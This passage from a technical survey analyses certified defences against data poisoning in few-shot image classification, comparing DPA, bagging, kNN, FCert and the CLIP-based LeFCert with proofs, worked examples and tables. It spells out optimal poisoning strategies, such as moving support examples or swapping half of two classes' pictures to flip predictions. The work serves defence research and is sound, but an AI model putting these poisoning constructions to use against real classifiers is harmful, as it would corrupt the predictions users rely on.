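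In a 5-way 5-shot task, a random subsample of five examples contains one example of the true class on average, but it contains none with probability $(4/5)^5$, or about 33%. A classifier built without examples of a class can't vote for it. A part of the data formed by a random hash lacks the true class with the same probability. Even with a perfect encoder, the true class gets at most 67% of the votes in bagging, and the other four classes share the rest. The gap therefore can't exceed 0.59, while T = 2 would require a gap of more than 0.68.

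The voting rules therefore limit how many altered examples each method can certify against with these settings, whatever the encoder. The table gives the largest certificate for a correct prediction, measured as the total number of altered examples across all classes. The kNN and DPA values are for a unanimous vote.

| Task | kNN | DPA, parts by number | DPA, parts by hash | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
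| 5-way 5-shot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-way 10-shot | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 15-way 15-shot | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

When T counts all alterations together, these baselines cannot score above zero beyond the limits given here, but the limits do not determine how they score on real images within that range.

Part of the trade-off comes from the proof rather than the classifiers. The DPA certificate assumes that altering a single example is always enough to change a classifier's vote, which is too pessimistic if the classifier learned from thousands. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) computed how many label flips each classifier can withstand and included this in the proof. With this change, splitting the CIFAR-10 training set into 10 parts certified a median of 219 label flips, compared with 173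 for 1,000 parts. These results cover only flipped labels and very wide neural networks, but they undermine the idea that strong guarantees need many parts.

The improvement disappears when the parts are small enough for one flip to change a vote. This is always the case with one example per class, because an attacker can change the vote by replacing the true class's only example with something far from the query. A better analysis of the voters therefore can't improve DPA with K parts much. To benefit from this idea, a few-shot defence has to base each decision on more examples.

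### What pretrained encoders changed

The other way to ease the trade-off is to make classifiers that need fewer examples. Levine and Feizi had already shown how much this can help against flipped labels. In that setting the images are trustworthy, so all the classifiers can share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the average classifier's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 75.8%, and the ensemble reached 89.0% clean accuracy. At least half of the test images were certified against 392 flips.

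A public encoder provides such features without relying on the user's images, so the attacker may alter those too. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, measured how using one such encoder, CLIP, affects bagging and kNN. Without CLIP, bagging trained neural networks from scratch, and kNN compared hand-designed descriptions of the images' edges. With CLIP, bagging trained linear probes on the embeddings, and kNN compared the embeddings directly. "Size" in the table is the average certified poisoning size among correctly classified images.

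| Dataset | CLIP | Undefended accuracy (%) | Bagging accuracy (%) | Bagging size | kNN accuracy (%) | kNN size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | no | 75.5 | 55.9 | 5.0 | 23.0 | 14.3 |
| STL10 | yes | 98.5 | 97.9 | 70.3 | 96.3 | 138.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 95.3 | 56.6 | 20.7 | 32.7 | 164.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 95.4 | 90.7 | 359.0 | 86.5 | 929.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | no | 51.6 | 7.2 | 0.06 | 3.8 | 13.2 |
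| Tiny-ImageNet | yes | 75.1 | 62.9 | 19.5 | 58.3 | 51.6 |

Bagging reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38.7 points without CLIP and 4.7 points with it. With CLIP, the drop was close to zero on STL10 but 12.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so the defence can still reduce accuracy substantially even with a good encoder. With CLIP, kNN was less accurate than bagging on all three datasets but had larger certificates, which makes sense because one altered example changes only one of kNN's votes.

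Liu and colleagues tuned every method to maximize its average certificate, which probably lowered their accuracy somewhat. A method can also have a large average certificate and low accuracy. When kNN compared raw pixels on STL10, its average certificate was 36.6, more than twice that of the edge description, but it classified only 19.4% of images correctly. Jia, Liu and colleagues found that CLIP also improved certified accuracy at a fixed T, raising kNN's by 43.0% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could poison 500 examples.

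The encoder also reduced bagging's training time and storage when left frozen. On STL10, training linear probes took 141 seconds, compared with 1,860 seconds for fine-tuning the encoder separately on each subsample. Storage fell from about 338 gigabytes to 21.5 megabytes because the linear probes share one encoder. Accuracy and certificates were nearly the same with both methods.

These experiments are still far from few-shot learning. STL10, the smallest of the three datasets, has 500 labelled images per class, and the smallest k that Liu and colleagues tried for kNN was 100.

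### How much poison any defence could tolerate

A good encoder reduces the number of examples that a learner needs, and that number may determine how much poison any defence can withstand. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a query accurately, then no defence working from $N$ examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor that the conjecture doesn't specify. The intuition is that once the attacker has poisoned $N/n$ examples, a random sample of $n$ contains one of them on average, so the learner can no longer count on seeing enough clean data.

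The general statement is unproven, but Wang, Levine and Feizi proved it for several simple kinds of task. The one most relevant here assumes a perfect encoder, which puts every class in its own cluster, so that the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. This takes on the order of C examples. A C-way K-shot task has C times K examples, so the tolerable number of poisoned ones is on the order of

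$$\frac{N}{n} \approx \frac{C\,K}{C} = K.$$

Adding classes therefore doesn't increase the number of alterations an attacker needs to change one prediction, even though a 50-way 5-shot task has ten times as many examples as a 5-way 5-shot task.

When K is even, a more exact limit is K alterations in total, or K/2 in each of two classes. With that many, an attacker can replace half of the dog pictures with cat pictures and half of the cat pictures with dog pictures. Both labels then have the same mixture, so any method that learns the meaning of the labels only from the support set can do no better than guess which one means "dog". A classifier that also knows the class names could do better, and neither this argument nor the proof for perfect encoders applies to it.

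If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most efficient learner is already optimal up to a constant factor, so the way to improve the defence is to improve the learner. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training DPA's classifiers on more varied, automatically modified copies of the images, which let them learn from less data. At similar certified accuracy, DPA then tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs. Wang and colleagues also looked at nearest-neighbour methods, which had seemed to beat DPA when low clean accuracy was acceptable. DPA did about as well once its classifiers used the same image features and a nearest-neighbour rule, which suggests that the advantage came from the features and not from the way of voting.

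The conjecture concerns an attacker who targets one query. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the conjecture may overestimate attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, because they must use the same poisoned data against every query. For few-shot tasks, the unspecified constant is a bigger limitation, because DPA can be optimal in the sense of the conjecture even if another method could certify robustness to twice as many poisoned examples. That factor of two hardly matters when a defence tolerates hundreds of poisoned examples, but in a 5-shot task it can be the difference between tolerating one and tolerating two.

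## Certificates from trimmed distances

FCert compares distances, whereas the older defences count votes. Wang and colleagues based it on two observations. The first is that a good encoder places a query close to the examples of its own class and further from those of other classes. The second is that if an attacker has altered fewer than half of a class's examples, most of the distances between the query and that class's examples are unchanged. A summary that ignores the extreme distances should therefore stay close to the value it would have without poisoning, however large those changes are.

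### The classifier

Wang and colleagues label a query in five steps:

1. Encode the query and every support example, and measure the distance from the query to each example. The default is the squared Euclidean distance.
2. Sort the K distances of each class from smallest to largest.
3. Discard the K' smallest and the K' largest distances in each class.
4. Average the K − 2K' distances that remain.
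5. Choose the class with the smallest average.

If $d_1^c \le d_2^c \le \dots \le d_K^c$ are the sorted distances for class $c$, the average is

$$R^c = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c .$$

The user chooses K', which can be at most (K−1)/2, rounded down, because at least one distance has to remain. With K = 5 and K' = 2, only the median distance remains. The method requires no training. It needs only the vectors, so it also works with encoders available only through an online interface. Wang and colleagues ran it on newsgroup posts with text encoders from Google and OpenAI.

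In the one-dimensional example with dogs and cats, replacing one of the three dog pictures with a distant one was enough to make ProtoNet classify the query as "cat". With K' = 1, FCert discards the smallest and largest distances in each class. It keeps the 3 from the dog distances of 2, 3 and 10, and the 4 from the cat distances of 3, 4 and 5, so the answer is still "dog". This removes the 10, which would have distorted an ordinary average. Discarding the smallest distances protects against the opposite attack, in which the attacker uses feature collision to put an example of a wrong class right next to the query.

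### How far an attacker can move an average

Suppose an attacker alters T examples of one class, with T no larger than K', and wants that class's average to be as large as possible. The best strategy is to take the T examples closest to the query and move them at least as far away as the farthest honest one. The sorted list then loses its first T entries and gains T large ones at the end. FCert still averages the same positions in the list, but every honest distance has moved down by T places, so the averaging window has in effect slid T places towards the larger distances:

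$$\overline{R}^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i^c .$$

To make the average as small as possible, the attacker moves the T farthest examples next to the query, and the window slides the other way:

$$\underline{R}^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i^c .$$

No attack can do better. Among the j + T smallest original distances, at least j belong to examples that the attacker left alone, so the j-th smallest distance after the attack is at most $d_{j+T}^c$. Applying this to every position in the window gives the upper bound, and the same argument in reverse gives the lower bound. Wang and colleagues prove this by turning any supposedly better attack step by step into the one above and showing that no step lowers the average. Moving an example further than $d_K^c$ does not help the attacker, because FCert discards it.

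In the ten-distance task from the previous section, the true class had distances of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60, and the rival class had 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. With K' = 2, the bounds are:

| Altered examples in the class | Largest possible value, true class | Smallest possible value, rival class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

### From bounds to a certificate

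A prediction is safe if the predicted class still has the smallest average after the attacker has done the worst to every class. In an individual attack, the attacker may alter T examples everywhere, so the condition for a predicted label $\hat{y}$ is

$$\overline{R}^{\hat{y}}(T) < \min_{c \neq \hat{y}} \underline{R}^{c}(T).$$

In the example, this means comparing the two values in each row of the table. FCert certifies the prediction at T = 1, because 0.35 is less than 0.70, but not at T = 2, because 0.60 is more than 0.50. When FCert keeps only the median, the condition at T = K' holds exactly when every example of the predicted class is closer to the query than every example of any other class. One poor photograph, like the one at 0.60 here, can prevent that.

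In a group attack, the attacker has T alterations in total and must decide where to spend them. To overturn the prediction, some rival has to end up with a smaller average than the predicted class, and altering a third class does nothing towards that. So it is enough to check every way of splitting T between the predicted class and one rival:

$$\overline{R}^{\hat{y}}(t) < \underline{R}^{c}(T-t) \quad \text{for every } c \neq \hat{y} \text{ and every } t = 0, 1, \dots, T.$$

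At T = 2, the two alterations can be split between the classes in three ways. If both go into the true class, its distance is 0.60 against the rival's 0.75. If one goes into each class, the distances are 0.35 and 0.70. If both go into the rival class, they are 0.30 and 0.50. The true class has the smaller distance in all three cases, so FCert certifies T = 2 against the group attack.

As T grows, the upper bound can only rise and the lower bound can only fall, so a prediction that fails at one value of T also fails at every larger one. Binary search can therefore find the certified poisoning size by trying a value in the middle of the range, dropping the half that the result rules out, and repeating. With K' = 7, there are eight possible answers, from 0 to 7, so the search takes three checks. Each check only adds up numbers from lists that FCert has already sorted. The group attack requires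 more comparisons because of the splits, but even at T = 7 with 15 classes there are only 14 × 8 = 112.

The individual attack is weaker against FCert than its total number of alterations suggests, because only the predicted class and the rival matter in each comparison. With T = 3 in a 15-way task, the attacker can make 45 alterations, but only six of them can help any one rival overtake the predicted class. A prediction that passes the group test at 2T also passes the individual test at T, since the group test covers every split of 2T alterations, including T in each of the two classes. For a general classifier, the corresponding factor is C instead of 2.

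### Why distances carry more than votes

For the same ten distances, the general rule for kNN certified only T = 1, while FCert certified T = 2 under the group attack. The difference comes from the proofs rather than the classifiers, because a kNN proof that used the fixed number of examples per class, as FCert's does, would also reach T = 2.

In a vote, however, one corrupted voter narrows the gap by two, no matter how clearly the honest examples are separated. In FCert, the damage from one alteration is the step from one honest distance to the next. The first alteration in the true class moves its value from 0.30 to 0.35, which closes only 0.05 of the 0.45 gap to the rival. If the encoder puts the examples of a class at similar distances from the query, as a good one tends to do, these steps are small and the attacker gains little from each alteration. Wang and colleagues explain FCert's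 advantage similarly, saying that the voting defences, by design, don't account for the quality of the vectors.

The other difference is that FCert handles each class separately, whereas in kNN all classes compete for the same k places. In a 5-way 5-shot task with k = 5, an attacker making an individual attack with T = 2 can put two examples of each wrong class right next to the query. Those eight examples fill all five places, so the true class gets no votes, however good the encoder is. Against FCert with K' = 2, the same attack leaves three unpoisoned distances in every wrong class, and the one distance that remains after trimming can't be smaller than the smallest of those three.

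Under the group attack, by contrast, FCert cannot certify more alterations than kNN. Its limit is K', which is at most 2, 4 and 7 in tasks with 5, 10 and 15 examples per class. kNN has the same limits when the vote is unanimous. However, FCert can improve the share of queries that reach the limit.

### What the tightness theorem covers

A certificate can be small because the prediction is fragile or because the proof is weak. Wang and colleagues' tightness theorem rules out a weak proof for FCert by showing that T* + 1 alterations are always enough to change the label or produce a tie.

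The attack in their proof overwrites some of the predicted class's examples with copies of that class's farthest example, which raises its average distance. It also overwrites some of a rival's examples with copies of the rival's nearest one, which lowers the rival's average. In the ten-distance task, replacing the examples at 0.20 and 0.25 with copies of the one at 0.60 raises the true class's median to 0.60. Replacing the rival examples at 0.80 and 0.85 with copies of the one at 0.50 lowers the rival's median to 0.50, so the classifier picks the rival. Every picture in the altered support set is genuine and correctly labeled, so the bounds don't depend on an attacker who can produce an image for any vector. A user could spot exact duplicates, but slightly different photographs at about the same distances would work almost as well.

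This construction uses the window formulas, which hold only up to K' alterations per class, so the theorem needs a different argument when T* equals K'. With K' + 1 alterations in one class, at least one altered distance remains after trimming, and if distances have no upper limit, the attacker can make the average as large as they like. The cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, does have a limit: it ranges from 0 to 2. Lai and colleagues use this to extend the bounds to as many as K − K' − 1 alterations per class, by assuming that each altered distance inside the window takes the worst value in the range.

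This doesn't always help. If the distances in the example are cosine distances and the user sets K' = 1, two alterations in the true class can leave 0.35, 0.60 and one altered distance of 2 in the window. Their average is 0.98, above the rival's 0.75, so there is still no certificate at T = 2. When K is odd and K' is as large as possible, K − K' − 1 equals K', so the certificate cannot be extended.

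The theorem is also limited to FCert, and it is easy to construct another classifier that certifies more from the same support set. One such classifier fixes a radius of 0.4 before seeing any support examples, counts how many examples of each class lie within that radius of the query, and chooses the class with the highest count. In the ten-distance task, the true class has four such examples and the rival has none. Each alteration can lower the true class's count by one or raise the rival's by one, so the true class still leads after any three alterations. This classifier therefore certifies T = 3 against the group attack, while FCert can certify at most 2.

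It would probably be a poor classifier in practice. Someone has to choose the radius from trusted data, a radius that suits dogs and cats may be useless for two species of gull, and small whole-number counts often tie. But it shows that "tight" means only that the proof is the best possible for this method, which is a much weaker claim than that the method is the best possible defence.

### Why FCert stops below half

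With the standard bounds, FCert can certify at most K' alterations, and K' is at most (K−1)/2 rounded down. So it certifies nothing with one or two examples per class. Three or four examples allow T = 1, and five or six allow T = 2. The birdwatcher with five photographs of each species would need two more of each to raise the limit.

Statisticians know this limit from a much older problem. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough for an average, while a median takes about half the data. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, prove that no estimator can do better than half if it is translation equivariant, meaning that adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. For n data points, the exact limit is that corrupting (n+1)/2 of them,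 rounded down, is always enough. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credits this version to David Donoho's work of 1982 and notes that some estimators attain it. With n = K, such an estimator can withstand at most (K−1)/2 corrupted values, rounded down, which is the same as FCert's ceiling.

The reason is that a sample may not show which of its values were corrupted. One sample discussed by Davies and Gather has six values: 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, and the same three numbers with a huge constant added. The small values may be clean and the large ones corrupted, or the other way around. An equivariant estimator provides no basis for choosing between the two groups, and its estimate can't stay close to both.

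FCert's trimmed average is translation equivariant, so no other equivariant summary of K unbounded distances could tolerate more alterations in one class. The radius rule gets around this limit because it isn't equivariant, since adding a constant to every distance pushes examples out of the radius. Davies and Gather point out that prior knowledge, such as the range in which the true value must lie, can raise the breakdown point to 1. The radius is this kind of prior knowledge.

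### A limit for every method that treats labels alike

Whole classifiers are subject to a similar ambiguity as summaries of distances. The derivation below makes precise the earlier remark about swapping half of the dog pictures with half of the cat pictures.

Consider any classifier that learns what the labels mean only from the support set, whatever encoder it uses, and that treats all labels alike, so that renaming the classes renames its answers and changes nothing else. ProtoNet, FCert and the radius rule all qualify, apart from how they break ties.

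Suppose K is even, the classifier labels a query "dog", and the pictures in each class have numbers from 1 to K. The attacker makes two sets of changes:

- In the dog class, replace pictures K/2 + 1 to K with the cat pictures that have the same numbers.
- In the cat class, replace pictures 1 to K/2 with the dog pictures that have the same numbers.

Both classes now contain the same pictures under the same numbers, with dogs in the first half and cats in the second. Swapping the names "dog" and "cat" leaves this support set unchanged, so it must also leave the prediction unchanged. But the swap would have to turn a prediction of "dog" into "cat". The classifier therefore can't reliably predict "dog", and no valid certificate can cover this attack, which alters K/2 examples in each of two classes. If K is odd, the attacker gets the same result by replacing (K+1)/2 pictures in one class and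 (K−1)/2 in the other.

No method of this kind can certify any prediction against an individual attack with T equal to K/2 rounded up. FCert can certify predictions up to the largest remaining value, (K−1)/2 rounded down. A better method of the same kind couldn't raise this limit, although another method might certify more queries up to it.

Under the group attack, the exchange takes K alterations in total, so it does not rule out certificates up to K − 1. The radius rule certifies K − 1 alterations when all K examples of the true class, and no others, lie inside the radius. In a 5-shot task, it can therefore certify 4 alterations, while FCert can certify at most 2. FCert's maximum is thus about half of the best possible for the group attack, at least under ideal conditions, though it is the best possible for the other attack.

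A certificate has to hold for every altered support set within the budget, including those with perfectly identical classes, even if real attackers won't build them. Davies and Gather point out that their own theorem depends on a similarly exact symmetry. If one of the six values in the sample above is off by just 0.01, the symmetry is gone, and although the median still breaks down, it is easy to construct an equivariant estimator that doesn't. They take this as a sign that the link between symmetry and breakdown is fragile. Rousseeuw is less convinced, since breakdown is a worst-case concept and one bad sample is enough. His answer seems right for certificates, which must also cover the worst case.

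The derivation fails if the classifier doesn't treat labels alike. A fixed rule that breaks ties alphabetically could preserve some predictions of "cat" but lose some of "dog". A more useful exception is a classifier that uses the meanings of the label names, because swapping "cat" and "dog" then affects its predictions.

### Past the ceiling

Wang and colleagues attacked FCert itself in a 15-way 15-shot test, which shows how accuracy changes around these limits. They used a K' of 5, where the maximum was 7, and compared FCert with a variant that weights the remaining distances by each example's similarity to the query. The figures are accuracy (%) under an individual attack.

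| Method | T = 0 | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 6 | T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCert | 98.0 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 53.6 | 0 |
| Weighted variant | 98.2 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 40.7 | 0 |

With K' = 5, FCert averages the sixth to the tenth of the 15 sorted distances. Up to T = 5, an attacker can change which distances are averaged but can't get an extreme value among them, and accuracy falls by only four points up to T = 4. If the attacker pushes the poisoned examples to the ends of the list at T = 6, one of the five averaged distances in each class comes from a poisoned example, and nearly half of the answers are wrong. At T = 8, three of the five do, and every answer is wrong. Eight is also more than half of 15, which is enough for the exchange of pictures to defeat any method that treats labels alike.

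A larger K' would probably have helped at T = 6. With K' = 7, only the eighth distance counts, and seven alterations can't push it outside the range of the unaltered distances. The weighted variant did worse at T = 6, perhaps because the attacker plants examples in the wrong classes next to the query, and the examples most similar to the query get the most weight.

### Does trimming cost clean accuracy?

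In theory, trimming should reduce clean accuracy. With K' = 2, FCert uses only the median of five distances, which seems wasteful if none of the examples is poisoned. For normally distributed values, the variance of the median of five is about 43% higher than that of the mean, so the median is about as precise as the mean of three and a half examples. Discarding just one value at each end increases the variance by only about 14%. For large samples, the increase from using the median rises to 57%.

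Trimming can also discard the examples needed to classify a query correctly. Suppose the males and females of a bird species look very different, and the user has photographed two males and three females. A query showing a male might be at distances 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 from these examples, and at 0.6 from every example of another species. Without trimming, the correct species has the lowest average distance, 0.58. Its average rises to 0.63 with K' = 1 and to 0.9 with K' = 2, so FCert misclassifies the query in both cases.

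On the other hand, trimming helps when the outlier is a bad example, such as a photograph in which leaves hide most of the bird. Extra noise in the averages changes a prediction only if two classes are nearly tied, which may be rare with a good encoder and fairly distinct classes.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues found a clear loss of accuracy when they varied K', although Lai and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between removing outliers and keeping examples. Wang and colleagues used 5-way 5-shot tasks, in which K' can only be 0, 1 or 2, and each score comes from 20 episodes with five queries each. A drop of one or two percentage points is therefore one or two pictures out of 100, too few to tell from chance. The results suggest that any loss is small on these benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence about classes as varied as the species with two kinds of plumage.

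These tests also don't capture everything that changes when a user switches from ProtoNet to FCert, because the two differ even without trimming. ProtoNet measures the distance to the average example, and FCert averages the distances to the examples. For squared Euclidean distances, with $q$ for the query's vector, $z_i$ for those of the examples and $e$ for their average,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|q-z_i\|^2 = \|q-e\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|z_i-e\|^2 .$$

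The last term measures how spread out the class is. Untrimmed FCert therefore puts varied classes at a disadvantage, and gives the same answers as ProtoNet if all classes are equally spread out.

Wang and colleagues also tried different distance measures and found that the choice made little difference. Some measures must give identical results under their default setting, which keeps only the median distance. The median of the squared distances is the square of the median distance, so squaring changes neither the order of the classes nor the outcome of any certification test. If the user scales all vectors to length 1, the cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, so it also gives the same predictions and certificates. The choice can matter more when FCert averages several distances, because squaring gives the larger ones more weight.

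## Certificates that also use class names

A classifier can still use class names to tell two classes apart after an attacker has swapped half of their pictures, because the attacker can't change what the word "robin" means. Lai and colleagues' LeFCert therefore adds a comparison with the class names to FCert's trimmed distances.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a name

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, OpenAI's pair of image and text encoders, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It also introduced a way to classify images with CLIP using only class names. The user puts each name into a sentence such as "A photo of a robin", encodes the sentences and the query image, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the query. Radford, Kim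 and colleagues used sentences because captions in the training data were rarely single words. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, using a sentence instead of the bare name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and combining 80 sentences added another 3.5.

A class name can be as useful to a classifier as several labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues compared names alone with linear probes trained on the same image vectors. On average, the names did as well as four examples per class, but the number of examples needed to match them varied by dataset, from less than one to 184, with a median of 5.4. They attribute this to the fact that a picture shows many things at once, while a name specifies which one matters. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) gives the simple example of telling cats from dogs. Names alone were 99.6%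 accurate, compared with 84.2% for one example of each animal and 99.7% for sixteen.

### The score

LeFCert uses three kinds of distance for each class $c$:

- $d_i^c$, from the query to the class's examples, as in FCert
- $a_i^c$, from the examples to the class name
- $u^c$, from the query to the class name

By default these are cosine distances. LeFCert sorts the first two lists from smallest to largest, trims them as FCert does, and computes

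$$R^c = \sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} a_i^c\right) u^c .$$

The classifier picks the class with the smallest score. The score's first term is the image term. The second, the name term, is the query's distance to the class name, multiplied by a trimmed average and by a constant λ that the user sets. Lai and colleagues set λ to 25 for images and to 0.7 for graphs, where the task is to sort scientific papers in a citation network by topic.

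The LeFCert paper argues that FCert leaves half of a model like CLIP unused by ignoring the text encoder, and that class names and examples have complementary strengths. Other methods that combine the two need training and are too complex to certify easily, whereas LeFCert needs no training. The trimmed average is meant to make the blend adaptive. If a class's examples lie close to its name, the name describes them reliably and should count for more.

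Lai and colleagues start with a formula based on similarities, in which a class name gets more weight when the examples are close to it. They then replace similarities with distances, because the bounds need non-negative numbers. In the final formula, examples close to the name give a smaller multiplier, so the query's own distance to the name counts for less. Closeness still helps the class, since a smaller product means a better score, but it acts more like a bonus for classes whose names match their examples well than a measure of how far to trust the names.

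The large λ for images probably reflects the scale of the distances. Herzog and Wang show that CLIP's image vectors are much more similar to one another than to text vectors, and that this is normal for such models rather than a defect. Distances to names are therefore large for every class, and the differences between classes may be small. Multiplying the distances by 25 makes those differences large enough to affect the classification.

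### Bounds and a worked example

An attacker who alters T examples of a class, with T at most K', can shift both trimmed lists by T places, just as in FCert. The attacker can't change $u^c$. Since no distance is negative, the largest possible score comes from making both sums as large as possible:

$$\overline{R}^c(T) = \sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i^c + \frac{\lambda\,u^c}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} a_i^c .$$

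For the smallest possible score $\underline{R}^c(T)$, both windows slide the other way, so each $+T$ becomes $-T$. LeFCert certifies the predicted label $\hat{y}$ against T alterations in total if

$$\overline{R}^{\hat{y}}(t) < \min_{c\neq\hat{y}}\underline{R}^c(T-t)\quad\text{for every } t=0,1,\dots,T.$$

This is FCert's condition for the group attack with the new scores. We can see what the class names add by returning to the ten-distance task, with K' = 2 and λ = 25, and adding invented distances to the names.

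| Distances | True class | Rival class |
|---|---|---|
| Query to examples | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 |
| Examples to class name | 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.78 | 0.69, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.75 |
| Query to class name | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The true class scores 0.30 + 25 × 0.71 × 0.70 = 12.73, and the rival scores 0.75 + 25 × 0.72 × 0.80 = 15.15. Of the gap of 2.42, the image term contributes only 0.45. The bounds are:

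| Altered examples in the class | Largest possible score, true class | Smallest possible score, rival class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.73 | 15.15 |
| 1 | 12.95 | 14.90 |
| 2 | 14.25 | 14.30 |

Under the group attack, both FCert and LeFCert certify this prediction at T = 2. Under the individual attack, FCert certifies it only up to T = 1 because of the poor photograph at 0.60. With LeFCert's bounds, the same test compares 14.25 with 14.30, so LeFCert certifies the prediction at T = 2, by a margin of only 0.05.

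The theorem in Lai and colleagues' paper has a misprint. It sorts the distances from largest to smallest, which reverses these bounds. In the example, the "largest possible" score of the true class after one alteration would be 12.50, less than its score without an attack. The lemma behind the proof, in their appendix, correctly sorts from smallest to largest. Their experiments must have used the correct order too, because certified accuracy falls in their results as T grows. With the reversed order, the bounds would move apart as T grew, and certified accuracy would equal clean accuracy all the way up to K'.

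The bounds are valid but may be looser than FCert's. The proof treats the two lists separately, so it assumes the attacker can alter the examples nearest to the query in one list and those nearest to the name in the other. These may be different examples, and altering all of them could take more than T changes. Lai and colleagues don't prove a tightness theorem like the one for FCert, so a missing certificate is weaker evidence that an attack exists than it is with FCert.

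### How the attacker reaches the name term

The adaptive multiplier lets the attacker influence the name term without changing any name. In the example, two alterations in the true class raise its multiplier from 0.71 to 0.78, which adds 1.23 to its score. Two alterations in the rival class lower the rival's score by 0.60 through its multiplier. If LeFCert fixed the multiplier at 0.71 for both classes, the comparison at T = 2 would be 13.03 against 14.70, a margin of 1.67 instead of 0.05.

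A fixed multiplier could remove the limit on T for some queries. With one cosine distance left after trimming, an attacker who replaces the whole support set can make the image terms favour the rival by at most 2. The name terms would differ by 25 × 0.71 times the difference between the query's distances to the two names. If those distances differed by more than 0.113, instead of the 0.10 in the example, no amount of poisoning could change the answer. Lai and colleagues don't test this variant, so its accuracy is unknown, but it shows that the limit on LeFCert's certificates comes from its design and not from the use of names.

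As it stands, LeFCert can certify at most K − K' − 1 alterations, which is five in its most common setting, 10-shot tasks. In practice it certifies at most four. At T = 5, one altered example can remain in each trimmed list, and the proof has to assume that its vector points in exactly the opposite direction from the class name's, at distance 2. If the other remaining distance is 0.78, the multiplier rises to 1.39, about twice its normal size. Probably no real picture has such a vector, but the proof has to allow for it because it covers every possible vector.

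### What names achieve alone

A zero-shot classifier uses only class names, so poisoning can't affect it. LeFCert's certified accuracy at any T should therefore be compared with zero-shot accuracy. Lai and colleagues compare LeFCert with FCert, kNN and DPA, none of which uses class names. They describe zero-shot classification and call its performance "limited", but don't include it in their results.

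*Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette, 2024) supplies the missing figures for one of LeFCert's datasets, CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark of small photographs of everyday things. They tested CLIP on 10,000 5-way episodes, classifying images with class names alone, then with examples alone, using class averages as in ProtoNet, and then by averaging the two sets of predicted probabilities. They did the same for miniImageNet and several more specialised datasets. The first two rows below are 5-way 5-shot tasks. In the others, the number of examples varied, as did the number of classes, from 5 to as many as 50.

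| Dataset | Names only (%) | Examples only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 98.48 | 96.52 | 98.47 |
| miniImageNet | 99.38 | 96.65 | 98.88 |
| CUB (birds) | 91.96 | 96.74 | 96.37 |
| Textures | 82.18 | 85.59 | 87.90 |
| Traffic signs | 46.28 | 66.99 | 68.81 |
| Fungi | 23.21 | 59.38 | 59.67 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 6.48 | 68.96 | 68.67 |

On CIFAR-FS, adding support examples to the class names did not improve accuracy. LeFCert had a clean accuracy of 98% and a certified accuracy of 96% at T = 3 and zero at T = 5. Class names alone would have given about 98.5% at every T. FCert had 88% at T = 0 and 72% at T = 3, so the names are enough to explain LeFCert's whole improvement over FCert on this dataset.

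LeFCert's scores come from 50 queries, so one query changes a score by two percentage points, and the difference at T = 0 is not meaningful. The versions of CLIP may also differ. Ferragu and colleagues used a large one (ViT-L/14), while Lai and colleagues don't state which they used. A smaller version would do worse. *Continual Learning in Open-vocabulary Classification with Complementary Memory Systems* (2023) reports that a small version (ViT-B/32) reached 62.3% using only class names on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the dataset from which CIFAR-FS is drawn. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, because removing a wrong name from the list can never turn a correct zero-shot answer into an incorrect one. Even the small version should therefore score well above 60% in 5-way tasks. That may be less than LeFCert's score at T = 3, but it is far more than its score of zero at T = 5.

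CLIP's training data also overlapped with CIFAR-100 by about 5%, which Ferragu and colleagues say improved its score. LeFCert also uses CLIP and would benefit from the same overlap, so this matters less for the comparison.

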